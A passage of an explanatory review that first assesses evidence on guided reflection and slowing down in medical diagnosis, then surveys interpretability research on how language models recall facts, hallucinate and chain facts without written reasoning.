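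There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. Lambe and colleagues found some benefit in all five of the guided reflection studies they reviewed, but the same two researchers took part in four of them. Ilgen's directed search was fairly similar to reflection and used cases from the same collection, yet it produced no overall benefit. This may be because it didn't explicitly require participants to look for findings that supported other diagnoses. That explanation is plausible but needs to be tested by comparing the two procedures directly.

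Reflection also takes longer and has doctors look at the case again. Trials that gave doctors more time suggest that extra time alone doesn't explain the benefit, but those trials mostly didn't use misleading cases. A better test would give a comparison group the same misleading cases and the same amount of time, without the reflection procedure.

Availability bias is hard to reproduce reliably. In their timing experiment, Staal and colleagues, including Mamede and Schmidt, tried to induce it in 117 residents using Mamede's method and failed. The misleading diagnosis did come up somewhat more often in a few of the cases, so they analyzed those separately. Residents spent an average of 115 seconds when they gave the misleading diagnosis, the same as when they were right, but 136 seconds when they made some other error. The difference between the two kinds of error was not significant (p =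 0.08), and only 28 residents contributed to the average for misleading diagnoses. If the difference holds up in a larger study, a long time spent on a case could help identify doctors who are stuck, but not those who have been misled.

### How large is the benefit?

Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019) reviewed 44 studies of ways to improve diagnosis, with 4,380 participants. They could combine results only for guided reflection, which had a pooled effect size of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). This kind of effect size is usually the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary.

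*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), a later meta-analysis of 29 studies, found a smaller effect for a broader set of tools that doctors could use while diagnosing patients. The results varied widely, partly because three studies let participants train with the tool before testing them. Without those three, the pooled effect size was 0.20 (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). The benefit was not significantly larger for any type of tool, participant or setting.

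Suppose doctors score an average of 50% on a set of cases, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An effect size of 0.20 would raise the average to 53%, or about one more correct diagnosis in every 33 cases. An effect size of 0.38 would raise it to nearly 56%, or about one more in every 18. Either improvement would be worth having if the procedure took a minute or two, but most diagnostic errors would remain.

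The true benefit could be smaller. According to Monash Health (2020), an Australian health service, Prakash and colleagues considered the results "clear and likely to be true" in only 5 of their 44 studies. Journals may also have published successful trials more readily than unsuccessful ones. Lambe and colleagues doubt this because many of the published studies had no significant result, but a larger share of unsuccessful than successful trials could still be unpublished.

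### Why reflection doesn't help everyone

Reflection can only recover knowledge that a doctor already has. A doctor who doesn't know the signs of an overactive thyroid could fill in a table about the woman with muscle weakness and still blame the pravastatin.

This would explain why the same procedure helps some people and not others. In *Conscious thought beats deliberation without attention in diagnostic decision-making*, Mamede and colleagues had residents and medical students diagnose simple and complex cases immediately, after a distracting task, or after careful analysis. Careful analysis helped residents with complex cases but made no difference on simple ones. Later reviews give conflicting accounts of how it affected students on simple cases, but none reports that it helped them with complex ones.

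Part of this pattern may arise because residents already get most simple cases right, which leaves little for reflection to correct. But students have plenty of room to improve on complex cases, so a lack of knowledge is the more natural explanation for their results there.

In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, the students kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. When they did change it, they were as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. Having to think of more alternatives didn't help them correct mistakes. They could often name accurate alternatives, but didn't know enough to see that these fitted the patient better than their first diagnosis.

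So the students lacked knowledge of how to tell similar diseases apart, which can be taught. Hatala and colleagues taught students to read electrocardiograms by mixing examples of different diagnoses, so that the students had to compare them. According to Pelaccia and colleagues, these students were about 50% more accurate on a new test. This gain is much larger than the gains from reflection, although reading an electrocardiogram is a narrow skill and the students took the test soon after practising it or something similar.

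Reflection can also be used to teach. Lambe and colleagues describe a study in which Brazilian medical students who were given cues or shown an example of how to reflect became more accurate than those who reflected freely. Prakash and colleagues also see promise in immediate feedback and worked comparisons of contrasting cases, but the studies were too flawed for them to estimate the size of the effect.

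Ordinary training also matters. In Khan and colleagues' study, fourth-year trainees made fewer errors than first-years (p = 0.002), while neither extra time nor checklists made a significant difference.

### Would slowing down help more on a ward?

Nearly all of this research uses written cases, so it is also open to Croskerry's objection that a doctor with a real patient can use extra time to find things out. Only one of the 28 studies that Lambe and colleagues reviewed took place in a hospital. Physicians there used checklists during their shifts and tended to consider more diagnoses, but the difference was not significant.

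*Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* gives the objection some support. In it, 1,066 first- and second-year medical students completed 12,400 simulated cases, moving between the history, examination and test results and ordering tests themselves. They spent an average of 9.0 minutes on the history when they got the diagnosis right and 6.2 when they got it wrong. For the physical examination, the averages were 5.1 and 3.7 minutes. In the written-case studies, by contrast, wrong diagnoses took longer than right ones.

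The extra time may not have caused the better diagnoses, because conscientious students may both read more carefully and know more. Still, the students spent that time on the history and examination, not on test results. If extra time helps with real patients, it may be because doctors gather more evidence rather than reason more slowly about the same evidence.

Errors on real wards often involve missing evidence. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports errors in 15% of adult medical inpatients. In those cases, doctors had commonly failed to order a necessary test, act on an examination finding or consider the right diagnosis. Experiments with written cases can't show whether slowing down would lead doctors to order the missing tests.

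Written cases could also make reflection look more useful than it is. Experimenters usually tell doctors to reflect on every case, often choose cases that are likely to mislead them, and let them reread the full description. A doctor on a busy ward would have to decide which patients need more thought, and doctors aren't very good at this. Residents in Staal and colleagues' study were about 12 percentage points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. But they wanted to look something up for 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, which was not a significant difference.

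The few studies in real clinical settings don't establish whether slower reasoning reduces diagnostic errors. Hartigan and colleagues describe one in which hospital doctors used a guided reflection tool to review patients who had been readmitted. The doctors changed how they planned discharges, and readmissions within 30 days fell and stayed lower. That is encouraging, but it concerns discharge planning, not diagnosis. In another study they describe, emergency physicians who used systematic cross-checks had fewer adverse events. Cross-checking takes time, but it also brings in a second doctor who may know something the first doesn't, so slower reasoning may not explain the result.

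## How does a model recall a fact, and how does recall go wrong?

Researchers have mostly studied fast recall with short prompts about a named subject. Given "Beats Music is owned by", for example, a model that has learned the fact continues with "Apple". Roughly, the early layers gather facts about Beats Music, the middle layers carry information to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers pick out the owner.

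Recall can go wrong because the model has learned too little about the subject, or because it has learned a strong association that doesn't answer the question. Errors from a strong association are harder to detect because inside the model they look much like successful recall.

### Three stages of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, identified these stages in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models with 48 and 28 layers. They used about 1,200 prompts for each model and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so their account covers only successful recall.

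In the first stage, the early layers add facts about the subject to the hidden state at the last token of its name. Researchers can read some of these facts by converting the hidden state into words, as the model does after its final layer. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Most of this information comes from the MLP blocks. Switching off a run of early MLP blocks at that position reduced the share of such tokens by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

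Next, the last token of the prompt has to receive both the type of answer needed (an owner) and what the model has stored about the subject. Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to different parts of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject's name in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35–45%, with the largest drops at earlier layers. So the model first passes along the type of answer needed and then uses it to look up the subject.

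In the last stage, attention extracts the answer. Just before this, the answer is on average only about 1,000th in the ranking of words given by the subject's hidden state. Attention then moves it to first place. This extraction was visible in 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, so it is the usual route, but many correct answers showed no sign of it.

How models recall facts also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP blocks are important for recall in GPT-type models but finds that attention matters more in Qwen models. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes single early neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that each give access to facts about one subject. Suppressing such a neuron made the model lose its facts about that subject but not about others. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the other models tested.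 A detector that relies on one model's recall pathway may therefore not work on another model.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model can also produce an answer when it has nothing to recall. A prompt ending in "was born in the city of" calls for a city, and the model can always supply one. Chatbots therefore need some way to withhold an answer when the subject is unfamiliar.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study whether models recognize the names they are given. Sparse autoencoders resemble transcoders, but break down a hidden state into readable features instead of imitating an MLP block. The researchers counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they found some features that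 were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated a known-name feature, while "Turquoise Submarine" activated an unknown-name feature.

Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma chatbot refuse nearly every question in a set about unknown subjects, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made the chatbot invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The unknown-name feature also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the model that extract facts, so it interferes with the last stage of recall. However, these were large changes, about twice the usual size of the hidden state, and their effects were smaller in the larger models.

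Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to answer by default. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a set of features that leads to "I don't know" is active unless something suppresses it. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates known-entity features, which suppress the refusal so that Claude answers. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so Claude doesn't answer when asked which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, Claude answered fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

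A half-familiar name can cause the same error without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude refused to answer. The model seems to have had enough information to recognise Karpathy but not to name one of his papers. Once it had started to answer, a well-known paper from the right field was a reasonable guess.

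A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured this gap in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The questions had the form "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" and covered 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 with invented names. Before each model began to answer, a probe could separate famous from invented names almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99 or more). But when asked about each famous athlete five times, the smallest model got all five answers right for none of them, and the largest for only 19. This grading was harsh, partly because it could count a truncated answer as wrong. Under more lenient grading, the numbers were 6 and 33.

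The models also made almost no use of the information. In 2,520 answers, two-thirds of them about obscure or nonexistent athletes, they refused twice and hedged once. Telling right answers from wrong ones among the famous athletes was much harder. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 depending on the model and the grading, and 42 athletes are too few to narrow that range much.

### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

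A hallucination is a false answer that a model presents as fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides hallucinations by whether the model relied on something it had learned about the subject.

Suppose a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". This is an unassociated hallucination, because Portland is just a plausible city. If the model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it has made an associated hallucination. Obama was born in Honolulu, but the names Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text. The same association can also produce a true answer to a different question, such as when the model completes "Barack Obama taught in the city of" with "Chicago". Cheang and colleagues use "studied" instead of "taught" in their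 example, which is a mistake because Obama taught law in Chicago but studied elsewhere.

The Obama and Chicago example is only an illustration. In the experiment, the researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of thousands of people. They avoided questions about places because a city, a state and a country could all be correct answers.

To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next token moved. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares each of two probability distributions with the average of the two:

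JS divergence = ½ × KL(before, average) + ½ × KL(after, average)

Jensen–Shannon divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. As an invented example, suppose blocking "Barack Obama" lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 80% to 10%. If we treat all other answers as one alternative, the divergence is about 0.40. If blocking "Brenda Johnston" lowers the probability of "Portland" from 12% to 10%, the divergence is below 0.001.

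Cheang and colleagues labelled a wrong answer as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated wrong answers and 7,381 unassociated ones, so about 16% of its errors were associated. The results for Mistral were similar.

### A false recall can look like a true one

Inside LLaMA, the associated hallucinations resembled the correct answers at every stage of recall. The hidden states for the subjects' names were about as large as they were for correct answers, and as much information flowed from the name to the last token. In the unassociated hallucinations, less information about the subject reached the last token. Since the prompts shared the same wording, the hidden states there stayed fairly similar from one person to the next and formed a cluster that a probe could easily find.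 The last-token hidden states for associated hallucinations were mixed in with those for correct answers.

Cheang and colleagues then tested five signals for detecting errors, separately for each kind of hallucination. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Signal | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
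| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Checking whether the model's answers agreed when it was asked the same question five times gave a similar gap, 0.62 against 0.84. A model that associates Obama with Chicago will probably say "Chicago" every time.

The gap is large in practice. At a mid-range threshold, the best probe caught 60% of the associated hallucinations but also flagged 32% of the correct answers. At those rates, across all of LLaMA's associated hallucinations and correct answers, it would catch about 850 errors and raise about 1,130 false alarms. The corresponding probe for unassociated hallucinations would catch about 6,400 errors and raise about 260 false alarms.

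Part of this gap follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. They classed errors as associated hallucinations if they depended on the subject as much as correct answers do, so a detector based on attention to the subject was bound to have trouble distinguishing the two. They acknowledge that the sorting explains some of the similarity in attention, but note that interventions on the hidden states also had similar effects on associated hallucinations and correct answers. The test may also select for confident errors, because an answer with a probability of 80% can drop by more than one with 12%. That could help explain why the answer's probability was useless for detecting them.

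Still, a detector can't use evidence of strong recall to identify a wrong answer that comes from strong recall, however the errors were labeled.

### Popular subjects and refusal training

Associated hallucinations are mainly a problem with well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by their monthly Wikipedia page views. These are LLaMA's results for the least and most popular groups:

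| Subjects | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated hallucinations made up about 1% of LLaMA's errors on the least popular people and 29% of its errors on the most popular. LLaMA made fewer errors on famous people, but a larger share of those errors were hard to detect. A detector that does well on a test full of obscure names could therefore do worse for users who mostly ask about well-known subjects.

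Training a model to say "I don't know" has the same problem. The researchers trained LLaMA to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had produced unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations, about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had previously answered correctly.

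Training directly on associated hallucinations didn't solve this. The model then refused 33% of new questions that had led to associated hallucinations and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones. The known-name features suggest that one reason may be that a model can learn to refuse when a name is unfamiliar, but Obama's name is familiar whether the model correctly answers "Honolulu" or wrongly answers "Chicago".

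### What the counts can't tell us

The counts don't show how often strong recall fails, because Cheang and colleagues didn't sort the correct answers with the attention test. LLaMA produced 1,406 associated hallucinations and 3,506 correct answers, so the error rate would be 29% only if every correct answer came from strong recall. The cutoff was the average for correct answers, so some of them must have fallen below it, and those would have counted as unassociated if they had been wrong.

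If half of the correct answers fell below the cutoff, 1,406 of 3,159 answers that relied strongly on the subject would be wrong (45%), compared with 81% of the others. A different split would give different rates, so the study shows how detectable each kind of error is but not how often each pathway produces errors.

It also doesn't compare recall with latent inference. Every question asked for a single fact, and an unassociated hallucination is closer to a guess than to a chain of reasoning. If the model reached an answer through a bridge entity, that answer would usually depend on the subject too, so the attention test couldn't distinguish it from direct recall.

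### When the wrong association wins

Cheang and colleagues classified errors after the model had made them. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* by creating the misleading association themselves. They trained small models on profiles of fictional people and controlled how strongly surnames correlated with facts such as birth city. At a strength of 0.9, the surname determined the fact nine times out of ten. They then tested several detectors, including probes and measures of confidence.

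Some detectors worked well when surnames carried no information, but their performance fell sharply as the link grew stronger. The trained models also became less likely to refuse questions about people who were not in their training data. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million. Because the researchers changed only the strength of the link, these results are good evidence that a strong association can itself make errors harder to detect.

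A similar pattern appeared in larger models, including GPT-5, on a set of factual questions called SimpleQA. The models were more confident and more consistent when the names in the question and in their answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, most detectors did barely better than chance on the answers with the most overlap. This evidence is weaker because appearing in the same article is only a rough sign of what a model has learned to associate.

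A strong association doesn't always lead to an error, because another association may outweigh it. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The question described a musician on Warner Bros. Records who was not associated with the All-Stars. The correct answer was Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton. Both musicians fit the record label, and the model may have linked it more strongly to Clapton.

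Under some simplifying assumptions, including that the model knows both sets of facts, Tong and colleagues describe the contest like this:

odds of the right answer ∝ (frequency of right association ÷ frequency of wrong association) × (fit of the question to right association ÷ fit to wrong association)

If the wrong association is four times as common in training and the wording favours the right one by two to one, the product of the two ratios favours the wrong answer by two to one. Tong and colleagues tested the effect of frequency by giving three models extra training on fictional people. The more often the training paired a fact with one person, the more that fact pushed the model towards choosing that person.

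They also measured how much individual keywords, such as the name of an award, affected the model's choice between two scientists. Neutralising a keyword shifted the model's preference by about as much when it had been right (0.50 on their scale) as when it had been wrong (0.45). But keywords favoured different scientists more often when the model was wrong (19.3% of pairs) than when it was right (13.7%). Measuring the strength of an association alone won't reveal an error, because the outcome also depends on which answer the association supports and what opposes it.

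This suggests a way to detect some of the errors that probes miss. Tong and colleagues remove the most influential keyword and have the model answer again. If the keyword was misleading, the model often gives the right answer. If the keyword was good evidence, the model tends to become unsure instead of switching to the other candidate. The method reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about scientists when the model had the relevant knowledge.

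That is far better than the 0.69 of Cheang and colleagues' best probe, but the tasks are very different. The questions about scientists offer two candidates and several clues, so the model can still use the remaining clues after losing one. "Barack Obama was born in the city of" has only one informative clue, "Barack Obama", and without it the prompt doesn't identify whose birthplace to give.

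## How does a model chain facts without writing the steps, and where does the chain break?

When a question needs two facts, a model can make any error it could make when recalling one, and it can also know both facts but fail to combine them. Researchers have found several places where the chain breaks, and have also found that models sometimes answer correctly without chaining the facts.

### From Dallas to Austin

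In the best-known example of latent inference, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital", because it pushes the model towards naming a capital city. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activated "say Austin". Another path led from Dallas to "say Austin" without going through Texas, so stepwise inference and a shortcut both led to the same answer.

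The researchers then tested these steps in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. Finally, they identified the California features by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, then substituted them for the Texas features in the original prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", so it must have been using the state to find the capital.

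The swap doesn't show how much the direct path from Dallas to Austin matters when the features are left unchanged. Strong California features may have outweighed that path's effect. On the original prompt, both paths lead to the correct answer, "Austin", so that answer doesn't show that the Texas step was necessary.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on 50 prompts in newer Claude models. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". When they replaced the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across all the prompts, replacing the bridge entity with a random alternative of the same type produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the bridge entity took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model used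 the bridge before it had the answer, although the representation of "spider" may already have contained some of the answer "8". When a swap failed, the model may have taken a shortcut, or the method may have missed part of the bridge entity's representation.

### The compositionality gap

Researchers call the failure to combine known facts the compositionality gap. To measure it, they ask a model each single-fact question separately and keep only the multi-step questions for which it gets all the facts right:

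compositionality gap = combined questions answered wrongly ÷ combined questions whose separate facts the model knows

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested two older models on MQuAKE, a set of questions that need up to four facts. Their counts give these gaps:

| Facts needed | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% (298 of 531) | 41% (420 of 1,029) |
| 3 | 73% (366 of 499) | 59% (477 of 807) |
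| 4 | 81% (178 of 220) | 59% (397 of 672) |

Missing facts can't explain these failures, because the calculation leaves out every question with a fact the model got wrong. Shortcuts are a bigger problem, because when a model gets both facts right but answers the question through a direct association, the answer still counts as a success. The gap therefore probably understates how often latent inference fails.

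### Tests without shortcuts

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" without knowing the year, either because the country often appears near her name or because it is a common answer. The researchers therefore dropped questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

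Pan and colleagues report that accuracy drops by nearly a factor of three when researchers remove such shortcuts. Shortcuts may not account for the whole drop, because names that never appear together are probably more obscure on average, which could also make the remaining questions harder.

Researchers can also write questions that nobody is likely to have asked before. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt combined unrelated facts, as in "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + (atomic number of Rubidium))?" Rubidium is element 37 and Roger Martin du Gard won in 1937, but probably few texts mention both him and rubidium. Greenblatt also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. He chose question types for which always giving the most common answer would be right less than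 5% of the time.

The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's written reasoning, and so counted any response that included it as wrong. There is a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high, because the service that ran the model may sometimes have left the reasoning out of its responses. The scores also aren't compositionality gaps, since a model may have failed some questions because it didn't know a fact. Still, the improvement since GPT-4 is large, and all three models now have successors. Lindsey describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as much better at unwritten problem-solving, which suggests that the improvement has continued.

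Other researchers train models on invented facts so they can control exactly what the training data contains. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models answered one-step questions about invented people with up to 97% accuracy. But in most settings they nearly always failed questions like "What is the birthday of X's friend?" if the person hadn't appeared in multi-step training examples. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports similar failures after training on ordinary text. Most models were close to random guessing on two-step questions about birth years. Only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, began to do better, and most of their advantage vanished when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

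These models were small by current standards, so their results don't conflict with Gemini's 60%. Testing models on invented facts may also understate their ability to do latent inference. Greenblatt cites work by Balesni and colleagues in which models were much worse at combining invented facts, learned in extra training, than facts from their original training.

### Where the chain breaks

Sometimes the model never forms the bridge entity, often because it doesn't know one of the facts. Llama 3 8B failed 721 of Liu and colleagues' two-step questions. For 301 of those (42%), it also failed at least one of the single-fact questions, so these errors are failures of recall. In these cases, the first bridge entity was also less likely to appear in the model's hidden states.

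The model may also form the bridge entity too late. Biran and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2024 after finding that many failures coincided with a delay in completing the first step. They tested it with back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and continues the model's computation from there. Pan and colleagues report that this corrected some of the wrong answers.

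Too few layers can't be the only problem, though. When Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt as filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two-step questions rose from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. (The scores in the table are with filler.) Filler gives a model more token positions to compute at, but it doesn't increase the number of consecutive layers before the answer.

In other cases, the model recalls the bridge entity but doesn't use it to reach the answer. Pan and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to apply the next fact to it. They also describe Yu and colleagues' finding that the bridge entity can be so strong in the upper layers that it outweighs the correct answer. On the Great Barrier Reef question, the model would then presumably answer "Australia" instead of "Canberra".

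Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed explanation of how this happens in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts linking made-up entities. The model saw every fact on its own, along with 273,600 two-step combinations that excluded a reserved 5% of the facts. After long training, it answered new combinations of the other facts perfectly, and it often answered correctly when a reserved fact was the first step. When a reserved fact was the second step, accuracy stayed near chance.

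The bridge entity was clearly present by layer 5, so the failure occurred in later layers. Suppose the model learns "the capital of Texas is Austin" as a single fact. Its lower layers retrieve Austin, and its upper layers only turn that into output. On the Dallas question, Texas doesn't appear in the prompt and emerges only around the middle of the model. The upper layers then have to retrieve its capital, which they weren't trained to do on the single-fact examples.

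Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training the upper layers further on the reserved facts, with hidden states as input instead of words. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, even though this training included no two-step examples. They also built a looped model, which passes the hidden states through the same four layers twice, so the layers that can look up a capital run again once Texas has appeared. It scored 97% when only the second fact was reserved and 84% when both were. With real facts in ordinary sentences, it scored 79% and 66%.

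These results make Biran and colleagues' finding harder to interpret. Back-patching gives the model more layers after it has found the bridge entity, but it also moves the bridge entity to layers that can look up facts about it. Either change could explain an improved answer.

In a related failure, the model doesn't activate the last fact in the new context. Liu and colleagues compared questions that Llama and GPT-J got right with those they got wrong despite knowing every fact. In the wrong cases, the later facts in the chain were harder to find in the early layers, especially at the last token. Sometimes the final answer appeared but never became stronger than the bridge entities. This is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't restore the missing fact to see whether the answer improved.

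Two of Greenblatt's tests also suggest that the last lookup is difficult. Claude Opus 4.5 got 86% of questions right when it had to add two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. It got only 7% right when it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum. The facts in the two sets differed somewhat, but a model that good at the sums must often have failed at the final step. But Opus 4.5 could follow a chain when it could read each fact instead of recalling it. It made no mistakes on two- and three-step chains when the prompt contained tables of all the necessary facts and repeated them along with the question.

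Finally, a shortcut can supply a plausible wrong answer. Pan and colleagues describe experiments by Ju and colleagues on knowledge editing, which changes a fact stored in a model. If researchers edit a model to place the Great Barrier Reef in Japan, it should give Tokyo as the capital of the country that has the reef. But a direct association between the reef and Canberra can survive the edit and produce the old answer. Ju and colleagues traced many editing failures to neurons that carried such direct links. Shortcuts can therefore cause errors, but these experiments don't measure how many errors they cause in unedited models.

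### Does the model take the steps in order?

Liu and colleagues found that longer chains don't follow the simple sequence the Dallas example suggests, in which earlier layers find the bridge entity and later layers use it to find the answer. To see which entities the hidden states contained, they copied the states into a separate prompt and had the model continue it.

On two-step questions that Llama got right, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 4.6 on average, at the subject's name, and the answer appeared at layer 10.1, at the last token. On four-step questions, the answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity, which appeared at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They suggest that the early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects among them.

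However, an answer that appears early may not have much effect. Disrupting GPT-J's early layers at the last few tokens lowered the correct answer's probability more than disrupting them at the subject's name. In Llama, the stronger model, disrupting the last tokens mattered much less. The researchers also didn't exclude questions with possible shortcuts, so the early answer might come from a direct association between the answer and other words in the question.

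That could explain why Gurnee and colleagues saw the expected order in a calculation. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 became prominent in turn, followed by the answer, 49. Few models will have memorised that sum, but a model may get an answer to a four-step factual question straight from its wording.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) show in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* that a model can answer new two-step questions without taking two steps. They first trained small models only on single facts, and the models failed at every kind of combination. They then added examples that map each bridge entity to itself, such as "Texas → Texas", which they call an identity bridge. With these examples, the models could answer two-step questions they had never seen. Even a one-layer model could do this, although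 one layer cannot first find Texas and then look up its capital.

The one-layer model works by addition. Each word in the question gives a score to every possible answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. With invented scores, the Dallas question might look like this:

| | Texas | Austin | California | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "state" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
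| "capital" | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Austin wins because "Dallas" gives it 2 points, even though no training example paired the two. The identity bridge gives the word "Texas" a high score for Texas, and the fact about its capital gives it a high score for Austin. Training favours solutions in which words share patterns of scores. Since "Dallas" must also have a high score for Texas, it picks up some of the score for Austin. Without the identity bridge, "Dallas" would score every capital equally, and Texas would win.

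This shortcut works less well when a subject has many possible chains. Accuracy was nearly perfect with one chain per subject but fell steadily as the number rose to nine. For example, a model asked for the birthplace of a film's director could easily name the star's or composer's birthplace instead if the film's title is also associated with those places. The wrong answer would be a real city connected to the film, so a user might not notice the mistake.

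Lin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues disagree about what a correct answer to a new two-step question shows. Zhang and colleagues' model reached the answer by chaining the two facts. Once the model had learned to generalise, its answer often stayed correct when they replaced the bridge entity's hidden state with one for the same entity from a different fact. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' simplest models, a correct answer came from a direct association formed during training.

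Differences in training may explain much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on hundreds of thousands of two-step examples, with 20 relations per entity, which would make direct associations less useful. Lin and colleagues' models saw no two-step examples and had at most nine chains per subject. When they used training settings that favour simpler solutions, accuracy on the harder sets recovered, and the hidden states for the first step moved closer to those for the bridge entity. So a model may start to chain facts when shortcuts no longer work well enough.

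It is less clear which explanation fits large models. Lin and colleagues gave several of them extra training on single facts, then tested them on prompts that left out the first step, such as a novel's title followed by "was born in the city of". The correct city became more likely, especially for the two-step questions that the models had learned to answer. The models may have formed a direct link between the novel and the city, or they may have treated the odd wording as a reference to the novel's author, in which case they would still be using the bridge entity.

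Gurnee and colleagues' swaps show that the bridge entity often matters in large models, but they don't rule out a parallel direct path like the one in the Dallas example. To find out which path causes the errors, researchers would need to measure both on the same questions, including ones the model gets wrong.

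## Are recall and inference separate mechanisms?

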